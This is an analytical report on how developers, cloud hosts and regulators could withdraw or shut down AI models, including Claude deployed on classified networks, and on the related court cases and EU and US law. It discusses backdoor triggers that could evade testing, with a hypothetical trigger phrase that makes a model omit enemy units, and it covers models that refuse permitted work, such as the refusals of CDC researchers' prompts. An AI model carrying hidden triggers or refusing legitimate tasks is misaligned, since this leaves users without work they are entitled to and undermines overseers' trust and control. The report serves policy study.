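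Amazon and Google have long prohibited customers on ordinary terms from reselling their cloud services, and have separate programmes for approved partners. All these companies revise their terms often, so a business that plans to resell access needs to read the current version and probably needs a written agreement.

OpenRouter requires its users to follow the terms of the hosts behind its models. The marketing team could therefore be bound by the rules of a host it didn't choose and may not be able to identify.

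Approval matters in an emergency because it gives the developer a contract with the reseller and someone there to contact. The developer can tell an approved reseller to remove a model or cut off a buyer, and can threaten the reseller's own access if it refuses. The difference between a product and plain resale isn't always clear, though. A chat app that adds little more than its own branding to Claude could be described as either.

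### Accounts with strangers behind them

Some sellers offer access to a model without permission. They generally gather accounts with a developer or platform, share them among their buyers, and keep the buyers' names to themselves. The account holders may look like ordinary customers to the developer, and even a careful identity check verifies only the person who opened the account.

Suspending one account works badly against a seller that has several, because the seller can move its buyers to the others. Honest buyers and abusers may share an account, so the developer has to cut off both or neither. When many people share an account, one person's misuse is also harder to spot, because each request may seem unrelated to the next. Heavy use at all hours or a jumble of unrelated tasks may reveal this kind of reselling, but a large legitimate product can look similar.

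A recall reaches aggregators, resellers and products built on a model because their requests go to a host that has stopped serving it. A stop limited to certain people probably doesn't reach these buyers. The June directive concerned foreign nationals, and even if Anthropic had known every account holder's nationality, it would not have known who was using a shared account.

Buyers have little protection. They have no contract with the developer, nobody has to warn them of a stop, and the seller can read whatever they send. They also can't be sure which model is answering.

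On September 10, 2026, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies in a report on "illicit distillation", the unauthorised use of Claude's answers to train other models, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL. Anthropic alleged that one of them, Moonshot AI, had forwarded requests from users of its Kimi assistant to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot had already denied distillation in July, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear. If the allegation is true, some Kimi users were using Claude without knowing it. If Anthropic had closed the accounts involved, those users might have noticed only that Kimi's answers had changed.

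## Can a developer stop a model inside a classified or isolated cloud?

Recalling a model from every host is harder when one host is an isolated cloud, which is either cut off from the public internet or run separately for one government or region. The developer may not be able to see whether its model is running there. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over this in court for much of 2026, so some of the evidence comes from sworn statements.

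### Claude on the classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. It reached their classified networks through Amazon's cloud and Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reports that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. A defence official told the outlet that a key reason was that it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's joint cloud programme.

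Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop the two bans.

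On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, became formal on March 3.

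The justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's limits. He also worried about "backdoors" and the model degrading as Anthropic introduced new data.

In February, Michael had described a somewhat different fear to reporters, that the model itself might work out what its users were trying to do during a mission and stop working. Nobody at Anthropic would have to intervene, because the refusal would come from the model's training. The two fears had very different outcomes in court.

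### Anthropic's sworn reply

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the memo in sworn declarations. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" he wrote in March, according to a WIRED report reproduced in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. He added that Anthropic's staff could not log into a department system to modify or disable the models during an operation, and could not see the prompts or other data military users entered.

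Changing a deployed Claude model in secret would be difficult, according to Ramasamy's account of updates. The model is static, so using it does not change its weights. Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software company patches a program, and instead has to train a new model and deliver it as a complete replacement. The cloud provider and the department then test the new model on prompts that resemble real tasks, and it goes into use only if they approve it. Anthropic answers questions during the tests but does not run them.

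Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the two usage limits were also purely contractual. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have blocked the requests and probably would not have known about them. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Ramasamy works for one of the parties, and his account helped its case, but he has relevant experience. According to AIChief, he spent six years at Amazon Web Services, where he oversaw AI deployments for government clients, some of them in classified settings. More importantly, the government was well placed to prove him wrong, because the systems were its own and it could have asked its cloud provider how Anthropic might get in. By August, it had offered no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a running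 model. Judge Lin treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded".

In March, the department told the court that it was working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leadership could not make unilateral changes to the Claude systems in place. This does not quite fit his account, because it might suggest that there was some way to make changes. But officials may equally have been taking a precaution before they knew how the system worked, and the department's later silence on the subject makes this more likely.

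Anthropic is therefore in much the same position on the classified network as on ordinary Bedrock, where Amazon runs a copy of the model that Anthropic cannot reach. On the classified network, nobody else outside the network can reach the copy either.

### Switching off, or refusing to supply

Ramasamy's evidence rules out the remote switch, but a supplier can also harm a customer by withdrawing its services. Anthropic could decline to deliver the next version, stop answering support requests, or let its contract lapse. As the table shows, none of these would stop a static model that is already running.

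| What Anthropic might do | Could it do this alone? | Effect on the running copy |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | No | None |
| Change its behaviour during an operation | No; it would need to deliver a new model, which others test and approve | None |
| Train new refusals into the next version | Yes, before delivery | None, unless the department installs that version |
| Withhold new versions | Yes, though a contract might forbid it | Keeps running, but falls behind newer models |
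| End support | Yes, though a contract might forbid it | Keeps running, but problems may go unsolved |
| Decline to renew the contract | Yes | Keeps running until the department or a contractor stops it, though perhaps without a licence |

A developer's support can matter a lot. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude was refusing some of its researchers' prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Without that help, the model would have kept running but been useless for part of the CDC's work.

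The government seems to have known that it depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Hegseth's announcement of the ban required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Days earlier, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. That threat makes more sense against a company that might refuse to supply its next model than against one that could simply use a hidden off switch.

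In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive offered a smooth transition to another provider and said the models would stay available for as long as the department required. On March 4, the company also proposed contract language saying that its licence gave it no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, but the negotiations still failed.

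The Defense Department, the customer, was also slow to stop using Claude. On February 27, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service at once, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, but the Defense Department gave itself months. Turning the model off was presumably easier than replacing it. People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that replacing what Claude did on the classified networks could take three months, or perhaps twelve or longer, because operators would have to rebuild the data feeds and check that a new model behaved as the military expected.

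### Amazon's position

The cloud provider had more technical power over the running model than Anthropic, the subject of Michael's memo. Ramasamy said any update needed approval from the government and its cloud provider, which WIRED identified as Amazon Web Services. If Amazon ran the machines, it could probably also have shut the model down, by mistake or on purpose.

Amazon is not a wholly independent check on Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in Washington, that Amazon Web Services and Google each owned 10% or more of its stock. But Amazon also sells the department a large share of its cloud computing, and it would risk that business by secretly helping Anthropic sabotage a military system. The department evidently trusted its cloud providers more than Anthropic, since it chose to work with them against the danger it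 saw in the company.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. Both courts considered much the same facts.

The California case concerned a defence procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the summer, the government had shifted its argument there from the model already running to the next one, saying that Anthropic might secretly alter that model's behaviour before delivering it. Its lawyers also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

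On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the law targeted covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She addressed the fear of altered models by noting that the department tested each version, decided when to install it, and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

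That finding is stronger legally than technically. Testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts a model might receive, so they could miss a model trained to misbehave in response to one rare phrase. The department never made this argument with evidence, and it had no sign that Anthropic had done or planned this. But buyers have reason to worry about hidden behaviour in a delivered model from any developer.

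The case in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On September 25, the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that Claude's training could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment.

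Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to keep it from performing national security functions. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depended on what the company did, not why.

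The examples behind this conclusion are weaker than the principle. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court cited refusals at one agency and a claim by Anthropic that a possible operation would violate its terms. The refusals were presumably those at the CDC, which was not using Claude Gov. Judge Lin found only two things about the operation: an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

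Still, the majority identified the one kind of stop that works inside an isolated network, which is a refusal trained into the model. Suspending a customer or withdrawing a model requires access to something outside the weights, such as an account or a server. A trained refusal goes wherever the weights go and needs no connection to the developer. It is a crude tool, because the developer has to choose the forbidden requests months in advance and cannot change them after delivery.

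Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law did not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to a news report copied in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of sabotage. The majority's reading has practical merit, because a commander whose software does not carry out an order faces the same problem whatever the reason.

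Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and on November 18 the government urged the full appeals court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

Judge Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the defence procurement law, but the designation under the 2018 act stands. The department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It had set September 30 as the deadline for ending its Anthropic-related activities. Other federal agencies may still buy Claude.

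### Government and sovereign clouds

Some clouds built for governments are much less isolated than a classified network. Amazon's GovCloud, for example, is a set of separate US Regions that Amazon runs for government agencies and regulated companies, and customers can reach them over the internet. Fable 5.1 became available on Bedrock there on September 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026). Anthropic's extra rules on data retention, safety review and access for its most capable models apply there too.

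If Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw Fable 5.1 from GovCloud, Amazon could probably do so by refusing requests, as it did on ordinary Bedrock in June. It is less certain that Amazon would comply, because a government agency might have a contract that promises continued service, and Amazon has not announced how it would handle such a conflict. The June withdrawal does not show what Amazon would do, since Fable 5 had not launched in GovCloud.

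Amazon said in 2025 that staff resident in the European Union would run its European Sovereign Cloud through a German company, and that the cloud would be able to keep operating if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. An American developer's request to remove a model would presumably go to those staff, who would be technically able to carry it out, but it is unclear whether they would have to.

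Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. That model was static too. OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft to remove it, and Microsoft would have needed people with access to the site.

Google's air-gapped cloud, which has no network connection to the outside, is a different case because Google develops Gemini itself. Google sells this cloud as equipment that can sit in a customer's own building, and announced in 2025 that it would offer Gemini on it. Google can withdraw Gemini from its public cloud without asking anyone, but to remove it from an air-gapped machine inside a defence ministry, it would need the ministry to let someone in.

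### The cost of having no remote switch

For the Defense Department, the lack of a remote switch is a safeguard against a developer cutting it off in a political dispute. The British and French politicians who complained in June about losing Fable 5 overnight might want the same protection. But without a remote switch, a developer also can't cut off a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose Anthropic discovers that a certain phrase in a document makes Claude Gov leave enemy units out of its summaries. On its direct service, Anthropic could take the model offline in minutes. On the classified network, it would have to find an official or contractor cleared to discuss the system and convince them that the flaw was serious. Someone with the authority to interrupt military work would then have to order the shutdown, and Anthropic could not check whether it had happened. Anthropic would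 also be less likely to discover the flaw, because it cannot see how the model is used.

Isolation makes some flaws less urgent. Anyone with an account could have tried the bypass in Fable 5, but far fewer people can reach a model on a classified network, and an agent there cannot easily send anything to the public internet. But isolation does not make wrong answers less dangerous, and they may do more harm when they guide military decisions.

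One compromise would be a licence that expires. The model would run only with a signed file that the developer renewed every month, on a disk if necessary, and would stop within a month if the developer refused. Ramasamy's evidence that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model suggests that Claude Gov has no such licence. The department would be unlikely to accept a monthly licence, since it might need three to twelve months to replace Claude. A licence long enough to cover that period would be nearly useless in an emergency.

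The developer could instead leave control of the shutdown with the customer and ask for a promise to use it. A contract could name an official on duty at all hours, list the kinds of flaw that require a shutdown, and give the department a day to shut the model down and confirm that it has done so. Anthropic would still have to take the department's word that the model was off.

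## Whom does the law oblige to stop a model hosted by someone else?

The rules for frontier models in the European Union and the United States mostly make the developer responsible for switching a model off, even when Amazon or Google runs the copy that answers the requests. A law could instead order whoever runs the machines to switch the model off, so that the developer would not have to rely on a platform's or a government customer's cooperation.

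### The European Commission's power to order a recall

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, and for AI systems companies build on them, such as the insurer's claims assistant. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise other AI systems in their countries, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

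The Commission may request that a provider (the Act's word for, roughly, the developer) restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with yearly sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

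The European Commission can also act before it opens proceedings for a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order urgent interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (a first impression, before a full investigation) that someone has infringed the Act. In the ordinary procedure for a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

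Even a prima facie finding requires some infringement. If a developer had met every duty under the Act and its model still gave usable help with a nerve agent, the developer could argue that the Commission had no ground for interim measures. The Commission would probably reply that developers of the most capable models have a duty to reduce serious risks, and that this developer had failed to do so.

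In practice, a recall order is likely to come late. According to a European Commission FAQ, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when these are not enough. Article 93 also lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and lets the Commission make the provider's promises binding instead of ordering a stop. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's planned staff and budget too small for its task and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

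The Act adds some uncertainty because it defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems but uses both words for models in Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as preventing the supply of an AI system, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling one that users already have. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, also defines the words only for systems.

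The difference between a withdrawal and a recall hardly matters for Claude on a cloud platform, because customers never hold a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model might withdraw it by taking the files off the download site, but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### Who counts as the provider

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that first offering a model in the EU through a cloud computing service counts as placing it on the market. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is still the provider, so hosting a model does not make the host its provider.

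The guidelines do not cover a platform that runs a developer's model for paying customers, as Amazon does on Bedrock. But Anthropic develops Claude and sells it under its own name, so it is almost certainly the provider for Claude on Bedrock too. The table applies the rules to the main cases.

| Arrangement | Likely provider of the model |
|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock or on Google's own service | Anthropic |
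| An open-weight model that its developer uploads to a repository | The developer |
| A model that one company has another develop, and sells under its own name | The company that sells it |
| A customer or platform adapts a model slightly | The original developer |
| A customer or platform retrains a model heavily | The company that retrains it, for the new version |
| A developer has clearly excluded the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there | The company that sells the product |

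The European Commission (2025) sets the line between slight and heavy retraining at a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company retraining a model cannot find out or estimate that figure, the line for the most capable models is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. An insurer that adapted Claude to the wording of its policies would use far less computation than this. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few companies to cross the line.

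The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a platform can treat them as a good guide to whom the Commission would contact.

Developers that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the rules on such models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic still listed for Google's service in November 2026, came out in May 2025, so the Commission probably couldn't yet order either one stopped for breaking those rules. Fable 5 has had to comply since its launch.

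### What binds the platform in Europe

The Commission's main powers over general-purpose models, in Articles 91 to 93, apply to the providers of those models. Amazon is the provider of its own Nova models but not of Claude. It is not Claude's "distributor" either, because the Act defines a distributor as a company that supplies an AI system, and Claude is a model. On this reading, no article on general-purpose models directly obliges Amazon to remove Claude from Bedrock, even if the Commission has ordered Anthropic to recall it.

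The Act puts pressure on platforms through the developer. The developer of a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to do large-scale harm, has to keep reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. It also has to protect the model's physical infrastructure, and both duties apply even when Amazon runs the model.

The Commission can also demand access for an evaluation, including to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and the provider must ensure that no technical constraint materially hinders it. But Anthropic has no access to the account that holds Bedrock's copy, so it would need Amazon to give the Commission access, just as it would need Amazon to carry out a recall.

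A developer in Anthropic's position therefore needs a contract that obliges the platform to help, because without one it could be fined over a copy it can't reach. Anthropic would argue that the Commission cannot punish it for another company's refusal. The Commission would answer that Anthropic chose to hand over a copy without keeping a way to stop it. The Commission's argument seems stronger for any contract signed after the Act came into force, because the developer knew its duties when it signed.

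Other EU rules might apply to the platform or the customer. If the insurer's claims assistant were dangerous and in breach of the Act, a national authority could order the insurer to fix, withdraw or recall it. The order would cover only that product, and the model would stay on sale. EU product-safety law also lets authorities, as a last resort, make internet companies restrict access to a website that offers a dangerous product. An authority might try this against a cloud host, but the power fits an online shop better than a model that answers requests from other companies' software.

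The Commission has used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against a company that distributes a model's output. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot, Help Net Security reports. X and Grok's developer, xAI, belonged to the same group, so the case offers little guidance for a model whose host and developer are unrelated companies.

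### The legal basis of the June 2026 order

Anthropic described the June directive as an export control but did not name the regulation. The directive probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let the Commerce Department tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The department used such letters in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. Each letter binds only the company that receives it.

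The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that Fable 5's customers could make deemed exports through their own foreign staff.

It is debatable whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that earlier US controls on AI covered chips and other hardware. Chips physically leave the country, whereas a Claude user in Stockholm receives text while the weights stay in a data centre. In several advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, the Commerce Department had advised that letting foreigners use software or computing power remotely was not, by itself, an export of the software.

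In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought existing law left a gap. Anthropic complied with the directive, and the department lifted it 18 days later, so the dispute ended without a court deciding the point.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not publicly known to have received directives of their own, and Amazon said Fable 5 was removed at Anthropic's request. The government has not explained why it wrote only to Anthropic. Writing to Anthropic was probably the quickest way to reach every service, since it supplied them all and officials had already spoken by phone with its chief executive. A letter to Amazon alone would have left the model on sale at Google and Microsoft.

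The platforms were not free to ignore the directive, though. US export rules forbid anyone to sell, service or otherwise deal in a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If access to Fable 5 was a controlled export, Amazon would have taken a serious risk by serving foreign users after hearing about the directive. Greenberg Traurig's advice to customers supports this reading, since the firm recommends checking whether any supplier still sends traffic to the suspended models through "managed services or secondary platforms".

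Export law therefore covers hosts better than the EU's AI Act does, at least on paper. But because it concerns who receives something, it is a weak way to stop a model whose flaw endangers Americans and foreigners equally. In June, a restriction on foreigners became a recall only because Anthropic could not check nationality.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companies that train frontier models. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state order a model off the market, and a platform that only hosts other companies'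 models has no duties as a frontier developer.

SB 53 can still create a duty to stop a model. If a developer promises in its published framework to withdraw a model in certain circumstances, breaking that promise may break the law. Developers may find it safer to promise less, and they can change their frameworks if they publish the changes and the reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law and appear to have removed the ban. Even the June 2025 version put its duties on the developer.

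### SB 1047's two shutdown duties

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on both the developer and the host. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

The bill would have required a developer, before training a large model, to build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and any derived versions the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to state in its safety protocol when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure.

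Because of the word "controlled", a developer that had published its weights did not have to shut down copies on strangers' computers, which would have been impossible. But the word would have been hard to apply to Bedrock, where Amazon runs a copy that Anthropic cannot reach. Anthropic could have argued that it did not control that copy, and the state could have replied that Anthropic controlled it through its contract with Amazon.

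Companies that operated computing clusters, meaning very large groups of connected machines that could train AI, had separate duties. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to check who the customer was and what it was doing. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer used to train or run models under the customer's control.

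This duty would have suited a developer that rented thousands of processors from Amazon to train its next model. It fits the travel insurer badly, because the insurer uses far too little computing power to trigger it and Amazon controls Claude on Bedrock. SB 1047 would have given both companies a shutdown duty and might still have missed a developer's model that a platform runs for ordinary customers. A law meant to cover that case would have to name the company that runs inference.

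### What the companies promise

The companies' safety policies focus on the decision to release a model. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy promised to "de-deploy" a model and replace it with a less capable one if the company could not control the risk by other means. It also promised to document how Anthropic's safeguards would work in a partner's environment, which would include a cloud platform, but it did not commit the partner to taking a model down. Anthropic has since replaced this edition, so customers should not rely on it.

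OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mainly sets out the safeguards a model needs before release, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 takes a similar approach. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon's framework, from the same month, covers models that Amazon itself develops, so an Amazon customer could cite it if Nova turned out to be dangerous, but not if Claude did.

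Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if that is necessary to keep its systemic risk acceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, but the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Amazon's signature therefore commits it as the maker of Nova, not as the host of Claude.

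After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks. It also said it would set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. A mitigation could be a new classifier, so keeping this promise would not necessarily mean withdrawing the model.

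### Proposals to give hosts a role

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe what a developer could do when it discovers a danger after release. It could restrict particular users, limit how often they can call the model, remove certain capabilities or, at the extreme, shut the model down. They advise developers to keep control over access to their models and to agree with downstream users in advance that such measures are allowed.

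The plan covers models that people reach through an interface where the developer "or another upstream party" controls access. Bedrock fits, with Amazon as the other party. The plan would work there only if Amazon had also prepared, for example by agreeing on a contact and rehearsing a withdrawal. It excludes open-weight models, because nobody could enforce the restrictions.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud companies, as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They would secure models and data, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify that customers follow the rules, and cut off those who don't. The paper focuses on cloud companies because training frontier models takes enormous numbers of processors, which few companies can supply.

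The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The department could also have ordered the companies to restrict certain foreign accounts.

These plans concern training more than use, and policing use intrudes more on customers' privacy. A cloud company can recognise a large training run from the number of processors a customer rents and for how long, without reading any of the customer's data. It can't tell from those records whether a customer is using a model to write phishing emails or to handle holiday claims. To police use, the host has to inspect prompts and answers, which the banks and European companies that chose Bedrock for its privacy wanted to avoid.

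Wrongful cut-offs are a problem even with accurate checks, because few customers are dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 100,000 business customers, of whom 20 are using a model to prepare serious attacks. Its checks catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. If it suspended every company it flagged, it would cut off 18 attackers and about 100 innocent companies. A human review before each suspension would protect many of the innocent ones, but it would give the attackers more time.

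A duty to stop a model would also cost platforms money, because they would need tested procedures in every region and on-call staff able to judge technical evidence at night. Amazon can afford this more easily than a small company that hosts open-weight models. If only the large platforms had the duty, a determined attacker could move to a small host, a foreign host or their own hardware.

The most serious objection to a legal duty to remove dangerous models is that it would give a few companies power over other developers' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that compete with the ones they host, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. A platform could use the duty to justify removing a rival's model. If it faced penalties for acting too late and none for acting too early, it would probably remove too many models.

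A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could require a platform to carry out a regulator's order within a fixed number of hours, and leave the regulator to decide whether a model is dangerous. The regulator would send the order to the developer and every known host at the same time, so none of them would have to wait for another's request. The platform wouldn't have to read more prompts than it does already, and it couldn't use the power against a competitor on its own initiative.

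The regulator would still have a great deal of power, and the June directive is a reason for caution. Anthropic had hours to comply, although there was little public evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. If an order expired after a week unless a court extended it, a mistake would do less damage, and a week is long enough to find out whether other models can do the same thing.
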